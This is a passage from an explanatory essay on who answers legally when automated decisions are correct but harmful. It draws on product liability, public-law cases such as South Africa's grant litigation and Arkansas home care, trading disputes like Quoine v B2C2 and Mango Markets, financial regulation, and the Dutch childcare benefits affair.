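| It made only a component, and the defect comes from the main manufacturer's design or instructions | Protects a firm that wrote one part to somebody else's specification, but not the main manufacturer |

The first defence matters most here because the more faithfully a program follows a harsh statute, the safer its manufacturer is from liability. This seems fair to the engineers, who could not have changed the Act, but it means product liability cannot reach the body that could have changed it. The family would also lose some help in proving a defect. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, but a program that provably does what the Act requires has not obviously malfunctioned. They must also presume one if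 the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, so a company could not simply show the court its proof and withhold its specification.

Under the recitals, countries may also run compensation schemes that do not depend on a defect. Some schemes already pay people harmed by medicines that were not defective. These are a fairly close model for harmful but correct decisions, although a scheme for housing decisions would have to cover financial losses.

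The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, and many were running late. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The national laws will differ in places. Germany and the Netherlands plan to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft leaves it out, according to an updated survey by Covington (2025), another law firm.

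The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims under national law. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a person's breach of duty had influenced what an AI system did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's own law. The proposal might have helped a claimant who suspected a hidden mistake, but it would have done little for the housing family, because they would first have had to show that somebody was at fault.

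## How public law holds governments to account for automated decisions

Product liability law cannot hold a government responsible for choosing a harsh rule, but public law sometimes can. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a resignation or bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose these consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but parliament can take up the ombudsman's findings and put pressure on the minister.

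Suppose the housing authority publishes the Act, its program and the proof on its website. Bovens would call this transparency, which gives forums information but does not make anyone answer to them. If the family can appeal to a tribunal that questions the authority and can cancel its decisions, the authority is accountable to that tribunal. But the authority will say it followed the Act, and the tribunal will have to accept this. Parliament answers for the Act mainly to voters, and few of them will ever be in hospital for 40 days.

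### What a court can ask about a correct decision

Ms Johnson won her Universal Credit case because the minister's refusal to change the rule was irrational. Courts can also use other grounds to review a decision that a computer got right.

Public law requires, among other things, that the rule behind a decision was validly made. Ministers and agencies can make rules only within the powers that legislation gives them, and they often have to consult the public first. Proving that a system applies a rule correctly doesn't show that the rule is valid, so its decisions can still be unlawful if the agency skipped a required consultation.

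Courts also ask whether the authority gave up a discretion that the law required it to use. In *British Oxygen*, a British case from 1970, a ministry had the power to give grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. It accepted that a ministry handling many applications could adopt a policy as precise as a rule, provided it was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that rejects every item under £25 cannot consider new arguments, so the ministry would need to give applicants some other way to reach an official. Proof that the program never makes an exception would help an applicant who claims that nobody listened.

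A court can also ask whether the authority gave adequate reasons. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula for home-care budgets that cut some people's funds by as much as 42%, and refused to disclose it because it was a trade secret. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), officials who heard appeals would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". A verified program that records each step would be an improvement, because the official could at least see how it reached the figure. But an accurate reason can still give too little detail to be useful. Gillian Filyaw lost her public health cover in Nebraska in 2024 after receiving a notice that her income exceeded the state's standards. She could not have checked this without knowing which income the state had counted.

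Finally, a court may be able to consider whether the rule infringes somebody's rights. Engineers can prove that a program respects a right that is easy to state precisely, such as the right to be sent a notice before a payment is stopped, but they cannot prove that a restriction on a right is justified, because that depends on what the government was trying to achieve and what else it could have done.

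### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month to live on. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes how the South African Social Security Agency vetted people who applied online:

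- It looked them up in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of another source of money.
- It checked with their bank how much money had come into their account that month. If the total was above R624, it refused the grant, whatever the money was for.

If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

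A man with no income might receive R1,000 from his sister to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check would correctly find that R1,000 is more than R624 and refuse him the grant, and on appeal he could not explain what the money was for. A verified program would do the same. The databases caused a different problem because they were often out of date and supplied false inputs. The claimants cited a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

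In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. The sister's R1,000 is neither, so the bank check applied the wrong rule. Twala declared both checks invalid, along with the online-only application process, the ban on new evidence and a rule that limited payments to the available budget. He concluded that the government kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

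Twala also held that the R370 grant and the R624 threshold were unconstitutionally low, because neither had kept pace with prices. Someone with a regular wage of R700 a month was over the threshold even under his definition of income, so refusing them the grant was correct under the rule. But they had less than the R760 that the government's own statisticians considered necessary for food in 2023. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, within the state's available resources, so a court there can question a threshold even if the agency applied it accurately.

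Twala did not set new amounts, because he thought that was the government's job, but he gave it four months to produce a plan. He was bolder about the checks, striking down the legal basis for both even though the claimants had offered a narrower alternative in which the agency would repair the bank check and report back to the court. That left the agency with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire, which seems risky for a grant paid to millions of people. Twala himself accepted the huge risk of abuse.

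The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury's lawyer said the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. The agency's lawyer warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process, since the system has about 15 million applicants. Jason Brickhill, for the claimants, replied that they wanted modest increases, like the R20 rise in 2024, which cost about R2 billion a year. He added that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change the criteria. Voters could then see whom it had excluded, though those people would be no better off.

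Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government was delaying its plans for a permanent replacement until the court ruled. The agency was still checking bank accounts every month when the appeal took place, 19 months after Twala's decision.

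### Arkansas: coding errors and a harsh formula

Nurses in Arkansas used to visit people and decide how many hours of home care they needed under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' decisions with an algorithm that used people's answers to a set of questions to sort them into groups, which determined their hours. Most could get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. People with conditions such as cerebral palsy lost 20% to 50% of their hours, and some were left lying in their own waste.

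Some of these cuts were mistakes. The company that set up the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Engineers would probably have found this if they had verified the program against the designers' original formula.

The rest of the cuts seem to have come from the formula itself. If the errors affected fewer than 1,000 people, at least three quarters of the cuts happened because the program worked as designed, unless it contained other errors that nobody found. A single point, such as one for a fever in the past three days, could greatly change the number of hours, according to an article quoted on Slashdot.

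Arkansas could have foreseen much of this. The lawyer, Kevin De Liban, found during the case that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, had also advised the state to phase in the changes. He recommends letting staff adjust the results. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at his university, he calls what Arkansas did "really stupid" but defends the method as a way to divide limited money based on evidence. Arkansas officials said that the old system invited favouritism and that a substantial share of people got more hours under the new one.

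The courts did not settle whether the hours were enough. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice of the rule behind it. The ban would last until the state properly adopted a rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports. The state brought the algorithm back through an emergency rule, and Griffen held the state in contempt of court. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

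In 2018, a panel of Arkansas legislators approved rules that would have let the state return to the algorithm, although disabled people had testified that it left them with too little care. The state could not simply go back to relying on nurses either, because a federal official had told it that nurses could not use their discretion to allocate hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the system. But the replacement, introduced in 2019, found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and for many of them the cuts took effect before they could appeal.

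### New laws in Finland and Australia

Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Anyone who suffers a loss because an official acted unlawfully can ask for the official to be punished and for damages. When a computer makes the decision, it is not obvious which official has acted. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the Finnish tax administration for deciding cases automatically without a sufficient legal basis or clear official responsibility.

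Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act in response, effective 1 May 2023. An authority may now decide a case automatically only if the case requires no individual judgement, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules from data. The authority must tell people that the decision was automated, and those who disagree can generally ask for a free review by a person. A related law requires the authority to make a formal decision before it starts using such a system and to establish which officials are responsible for it.

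Finnish law would probably allow the 28-day program, since counting days takes no judgement. It might not allow South Africa's bank check, because someone has to judge whether a deposit is financial support or money for a relative's medicine.

Australian law has long treated automated benefits decisions as those of the head of the social security department, who may arrange for a computer program to make them. This avoids a problem that arose in *Pintarich*, a tax case from 2018. The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office still asked for the interest. A majority of the court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest.

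Attributing decisions to the head of the department did not prevent Robodebt. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging incomes. The rulings were not public, so most other people with such debts never heard of them. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that asked the right question and passed judgement, but the department faced almost no consequences. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law.

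Other reforms have been slower. In November 2023 the government accepted, at least in principle, the Royal Commission's proposal for a legal framework for automated decisions, and a year later it asked the public how to design one. From 10 December 2026 agencies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs use personal information. This transparency is useful to journalists and lawyers, but it doesn't give claimants anywhere new to complain. Since September 2024 most federal agencies have also had to name an official accountable for applying the government's AI policy, but a program that only averages incomes might not count as AI.

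### Is it fair to name an official?

Sometimes a lawsuit names an official only as a legal device. American states are generally immune from lawsuits in federal court, so people who want a federal court to stop an unlawful practice sue the official in charge. Filyaw sued the head of Nebraska's health department in his official capacity, so she did not have to show that he was personally to blame.

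Personal liability also requires an official's own involvement. In 2022 a federal appeals court let people who had lost home care in Arkansas sue individual officials over inadequate notices, because the plaintiffs alleged that each official had helped to create, apply or interpret the policy, according to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*.

This test seems sensible for other countries too. It is fair to make officials answer for approving a program's rules and monitoring its results if they had the power to stop the program and enough time and information to do this work properly. Otherwise they are in the same position as the caseworker who has to sign decisions she cannot change. The head of a large department has far more power than she does, but cannot look at millions of decisions a year. It would be fair to blame the head for carrying on despite knowing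 about a series of tribunal defeats, but not for one wrong letter.

If a decision is lawful, even a well-chosen official may have little to answer for. Finnish officials are liable for unlawful acts, and whoever approved the housing program did what the Act required. The family could reasonably ask this official whether anyone had reported the evictions. But if they ask the minister why the Act has no exception for patients, the minister can avoid the question by sending them to the same official.

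### The limits of going to court

Courts review whether a decision is lawful more readily than whether it is good. This is reasonable, since judges do not have to win elections or fund the policies they review. A lawsuit can still improve a policy that the court leaves in place. Twala quotes a 2009 case about free water in Johannesburg, where the city kept amending its policy during the litigation. The Constitutional Court ruled for the city, but thought that having to defend the policy had exposed its flaws and improved it.

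Winning may also come too late for people who have already lost something. Filyaw said Nebraska had sent the same kind of notice to 22,000 other people. She did not appeal to the state in time, and her health cover ended on 1 May 2024. In June she asked a federal court to restore it until the state sent her a proper notice. Judge Smith (2025), in *Filyaw v. Corsi*, held that the court could act only against a continuing violation. In the judge's view, any violation had ended when she received the notice, and her lack of cover was an after-effect. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), her lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to review the case.

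Most people never get to court. Ms Johnson's loss of £120.96 would not have paid for a lawyer, and a disabled person who has just lost half their care would find it hard to sue. The first order in Arkansas protected only the seven people who had sued, out of about 8,800 on the programme. The later ban applied to everyone, and in South Africa a think tank and a campaign group sued on behalf of the public. But such cases need organisations that can keep litigating for years. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the families in Idaho, told the US Senate that they were still in court a decade after filing their case and more than seven years after winning it.

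Ombudsmen and auditors can often investigate without waiting for someone to sue, so they are better placed to notice small losses that affect thousands of people. They usually depend on parliament to act on their findings, even when an Act of parliament caused the harm.

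## How financial rules assign responsibility for automated decisions

Banks and trading firms also use programs that apply fixed rules, but outside regulators can fine these firms, and customers and trading partners can sue them over a contract. Courts and financial regulators have therefore had to decide what the legal consequences are when a program works exactly as its makers intended and someone still loses a lot of money.

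### A trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell that make sure other traders can find someone to deal with. A program called the Quoter set the prices of these orders using data from other exchanges. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how this went wrong in April 2017:

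1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was off.
2. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders.
3. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software valued the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. Judging by the few orders left, it concluded that they might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
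4. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, the program used a price that the firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. This was 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market rate was about 0.04.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. The trading programs on both sides had worked as their programmers intended. At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back.

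B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said a completed order was irreversible. A month earlier, Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of the contract.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know about the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply to a trade that no human knew about until the next morning.

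Four of the five judges decided that courts should look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. They should ask whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He doesn't have to predict the exact mistake, just as a rule-maker only has to foresee the type of harm. It also counts if he learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it.

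Boonen had done neither. He had chosen the price mainly to keep his program running when it found no orders, and to protect his firm if something extraordinary happened in the market. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers with loans. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would not break down, but not about the terms of the trades. The judges relied on an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer has to keep the oats even if the seller notices his mistake, unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

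Lord Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a serious error. Boonen's email showed that he had drawn this conclusion himself. Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars when the trades could easily be reversed. He held this view despite Quoine's carelessness, because a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing.

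The majority found it artificial to imagine people looking over the trades when both sides had agreed to let computers make them. Their approach also gives traders more certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it received. Mance noted that nobody had relied on this as an objection to cancelling the trades, but it might be a serious one in another case.

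The ruling made Quoine, which had forgotten to update the Quoter, liable to B2C2. That seems a reasonable way to divide the risk between two companies, especially since Quoine could have put a right to cancel into its contracts. But Mance's test better explains why the trades look wrong. Most people would think B2C2 should give the money back, whatever Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program.

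### If nobody chose the price

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose that B2C2 had trained a model to maximize profit, and the model had learned that absurd prices sometimes succeed when there are few other orders. It might also offer ether for 10 bitcoin, without anyone at the firm having chosen that price or known about it. The majority's test would put B2C2 in an even stronger position than it was with Boonen's program, so firms would have a reason not to understand their own models.

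This problem is limited because the test also covers what people should have known and what they learn while the program is running. If B2C2's staff saw that the model kept making money from other firms' breakdowns and left it on to profit from them, they could not claim they didn't know. A court could also decide that anyone who trains a model to maximise profit ought to check how it makes money.

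Mance's test is easier to apply to a learned model because nobody has to work out what the model or its programmer knew. The test works best for glaring errors. If a model sold ether for 30% more than the market price because it had correctly predicted a shortage, a human trader might wrongly suspect a fault.

Neither test would help the evicted family much. The majority's approach would protect a program whose author had never thought about patients. Mance's test requires some kind of breakdown, and nothing broke down when the housing program ended the family's support as the Act required.

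### Is code law?

The majority held traders to the results of their programs partly because the traders had agreed to trade that way. Some cryptocurrency users go much further and say "code is law", meaning that people may do whatever a program allows. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase in 1999 to make a different point, that software can control behaviour much as laws do.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. It raised about $150 million in ether, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it. Members who left could withdraw their share, but the program paid them before it updated their balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the update. Someone with a share of 100 ether could collect 3,000 by making 30 requests. The attacker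 moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called this a legitimate use of a feature in the code.

For several weeks, the DAO's rules stopped the attacker from spending the money. On 20 July most of the network switched to a new version of Ethereum that moved the money to an account from which investors could recover it. People who objected kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

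If the code is the only statement of what a program should do, every program meets its own specification, so a proof that the DAO was correct in this sense would be worthless. The DAO's code would have failed a check against a separate requirement, such as a rule that no member can withdraw more than their share. The investors surely expected that limit, even though the terms told them to rely on the code.

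American courts have considered a similar defence in a criminal case. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an exchange that also ran as a program on a blockchain. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains that he traded with himself to raise the price of the exchange's token, MNGO. He then used his MNGO position as collateral to borrow other users' cryptocurrency, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

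In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. He vacated both commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, leaving the Justice Department to decide whether to retry them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because there was too little evidence that he had lied. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay. The program had also calculated the collateral's value on its own, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

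In December 2025 prosecutors asked an appeals court to restore the wire fraud conviction. They argued that borrowing ordinarily means intending to repay, and that Mango instructed borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compared the exchange's program to the software that banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that the people who ran Mango could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

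Using a false payslip to deceive a bank's software would be fraud even if no human read it. Eisenberg's case is harder because the program used a real market price, although he had inflated it. But the judge did not rule that anything a program allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that what the code allowed helped define what users could expect on Mango itself. The court did not find the code's permissions relevant to trading on other platforms, where Eisenberg had allegedly manipulated the token's price.

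More recent cases have not produced a simple answer either. In November 2026 a judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud and money laundering, a year after their jury failed to agree. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that they had run an Ethereum validator, a computer that helps confirm transactions, to take $25 million from automated trading programs. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that a man accused of stealing about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance argued that he had done nothing malicious with its code. At his trial, the defence also argued that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

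People who lost money may still have a valid complaint after an acquittal. Prosecutors have to prove a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defense that "the program allowed it" may defeat a charge of lying without settling who should have the money.

### Stopping a program that works as designed

Regulators try to prevent such losses by limiting what trading programs can do. Since July 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors because of their price or size. Similar European Union rules, which have applied since 2018, also require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their open orders at once. Both sets of rules were still in force in 2026.

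These limits apply even if the program is correct. If Quoine's exchange had rejected any order at more than twice the last market price, the trades with B2C2 could not have happened, and no court would have had to consider what Boonen knew.

A warning may not be enough to stop a mistaken order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. He dismissed a pop-up window that contained 711 warnings. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but $189 billion of it reached an algorithm designed to sell shares gradually through the day. The algorithm followed his instructions and sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled the order, and share prices briefly fell across Europe. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

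### Questioning the model and explaining the refusal

Banks also use models to value assets, detect fraud and decide who gets a loan. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from relying on a model. They warned that a model can be wrong and that a bank can misuse a sound one, for example by applying it to customers unlike those in the data it was built on. They told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" from people who understood them, had no stake in defending them and had enough influence to get them changed. Such a challenge might have helped with the Arkansas care formula, since nobody there had projected how large the cuts would be.

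The American regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a more flexible version that does not cover generative AI. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024. They tell banks to make a senior manager responsible for the whole process.

The 28-day program would probably not count as a model, because it doesn't estimate anything. But under the British principles, banks should also consider similar checks for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. Governments would need at least that, because a simple rule can do as much harm as a statistical model.

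The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations give people who are refused credit in the United States a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law for many lenders, said that this also applies when lenders use complex algorithms. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model to reject someone if it cannot find out why the model rejected them.

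The lender owes these reasons even if the refusal was correct, so the duty is a form of answerability without blame. The duty is limited, because the lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant, and does not have to defend its policy. In April 2026 the Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of the Act against lending policies that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule leaves the duty to give reasons in place, but applicants now have less chance of challenging a policy over its effects.

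National rules under a new EU directive on consumer credit apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay a loan, that person can ask a human for an explanation and a review.

### Managers who have to take reasonable steps

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019, gives each senior manager a written list of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager if they prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but parliament dropped that requirement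 before it took effect.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. In 2023 the regulators also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. To hold Abarca liable, they had to show what he should have done differently, not just that the system had failed.

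Managers are liable under this duty only if the firm broke a rule, much as named officials in Finland are liable only for unlawful acts. But the rules can cover harmful decisions that are otherwise correct, because since July 2023 they have required British financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Suppose that a lender's program adds a fee to every late payment, exactly as the contract says, and the lender's records show that many of the people paying the fee are in hospital. The program is correct, but the lender may be breaking the law by continuing to charge them. If it is, regulators can also punish the manager responsible, provided they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

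The most useful difference from the housing case is that a lender usually writes the rule its program applies, so a regulator can hold it responsible for both the rule and the software. The housing authority only applies a rule that parliament wrote, and regulators cannot fine parliament.

In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime and reducing its cost to firms, while keeping senior managers personally accountable. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of the year how far managers must go to prevent harm from AI. The "reasonable steps" standard is vague when a manager cannot predict what a learned model will do.

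### What governments could borrow

A government could adapt each of these rules. The housing authority might use them like this:

| Financial rule | Version for the housing authority |
|---|---|
| Order limits and a kill function | The program holds any decision to end support for a hospital patient or a household with children, and a manager can suspend all such decisions |
| Model risk management | Staff who did not build the program check whether a long absence really shows that a flat is empty, and can delay the launch |
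| Reasons for refusing credit | The letter states the dates the program counted, the 28-day limit and the section of the Act |
| Named senior managers | One official has to look for harm caused by the rule and report it to the minister |

A limit based only on the number of decisions would probably miss the patients. If the authority ends support for 2,000 households a week, 300 patients a year account for about six of them, too few to stand out. The program would need data on who is in hospital or who else lives in the flat, which the original program did not have.

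A kill function also has different effects in a benefits system. When a trading firm cancels its open orders, it usually keeps its existing shares and money. If the housing authority switched off its whole program, thousands of tenants might receive no rent support. The safe response is therefore to suspend decisions that end support and keep making payments.

Penalties are harder to transfer from finance to government. A fine reduces a bank's profits, and its shareholders may replace the managers. If the housing authority were fined, taxpayers would pay, and there might be less money for tenants. Regulators can withdraw a trading firm's licence, but they can't close the only office that pays housing support. An insurer can charge a careless firm more, but a government usually covers its own losses, so it gets no such warning. Personal consequences for managers may transfer better, but only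 if the managers have a large enough budget and enough staff to do what the law requires.

People can also leave a financial firm more easily than a government. Someone refused by one bank can try another, although this helps less if every bank relies on the same credit score. The majority in the Singapore case stressed that the traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and could have asked for a right to review the results. Even the Ethereum users who disliked the DAO decision could keep using the old version. The woman in hospital, however, never agreed to the 28-day rule, had no chance to negotiate an exception, and cannot remain a tenant under an older Act.

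Governments need to give the people affected stronger protection than a financial firm does, because those people have less protection of their own. Holding the family's case for a few days would be a start. But if the Act requires the authority to stop paying on day 29, the authority can't hold the case unless the law also lets it keep paying while somebody looks at the file.

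## Human review and hardship clauses

Suppose the law does let the housing authority keep paying while an official reviews the family's file. Even then, only a hardship review can help someone harmed by a correct decision. In an accuracy review, the official checks whether the program applied the rule correctly. The hospital dates are right and 40 is more than 28, so she confirms the decision. In a hardship review, she can ask whether the authority should apply the rule to this family at all.

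To change a correct but harmful decision, the official reviewing it needs a hardship clause, which gives her a limited legal power to depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. Aristotle called this kind of correction equity. Because parliament grants the power, an official who uses it is not changing the law on her own authority. The Netherlands passed a benefits law without a hardship clause covering the right to benefit, and for years its highest administrative court held that the law left no room for leniency.

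### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Since 2005, working parents in the Netherlands have been able to claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance with little checking, and parents had to pay the rest themselves. The authority began to check claims systematically only after 2009, often for several past years at once. A parent who could not prove that they had paid the full cost of a year's childcare had to return the whole year's benefit. Debts could reach many tens of thousands of euros.

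The law did not say what should happen if a parent could account for only part of the money. The tax authority interpreted it to mean that the parent was entitled to nothing, and the judges of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, accepted that interpretation from 2011 until October 2019. In the Council's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the judges examined their own role. The early cases had made the strict reading look sensible. In one, parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. The tax authority also argued that if it recovered only the contribution a parent had failed to pay, parents would have no financial reason to pay it.

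Over the years the shortfalls became smaller, but parents still had to repay everything. The judges mention a parent who could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands. One of the cases they decided in October 2019 shows how much the interpretation mattered. The parents had received the same amount in two successive years:

| Year | Received | Not accounted for | Repayment under all-or-nothing | Repayment in proportion |
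|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | €15,937 | €2,174 |
| 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | €15,937 | €8,016 |
| Total | €31,874 | €10,190 | €31,874 | €10,190 |

When the government proposed the law, the Council of State's advisory division warned it that a scheme involving decisions on this scale needed a hardship clause. The government did not add one, and the lower house of parliament rejected amendments that would have done so. The judges then treated the omission as deliberate, which gave them another reason to read the law strictly.

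Each institution could also justify its decisions by pointing to another. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it had discussed a softer policy at the end of 2012 but decided to follow the law after the court ruled against a parent. It discussed the idea again around the end of 2014, without result. The court, meanwhile, relied on what the tax authority told it. When judges asked what repayment would do to a family, the authority's representatives said parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months and would then owe nothing more, unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when it worked out what they could afford, so even parents with a payment plan could face forced collection.

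Some judges objected. The Rotterdam district court was already reducing repayments in proportion to the shortfall, and it explained why in a letter that its judges discussed with judges from the Council of State in February 2014. The Council kept to its position and never replied to the letter. From 2015 it encouraged settlements instead, and about 100 cases ended that way. This helped those parents, but the Council's judges later concluded that settling cases had probably kept them from changing the interpretation for everyone.

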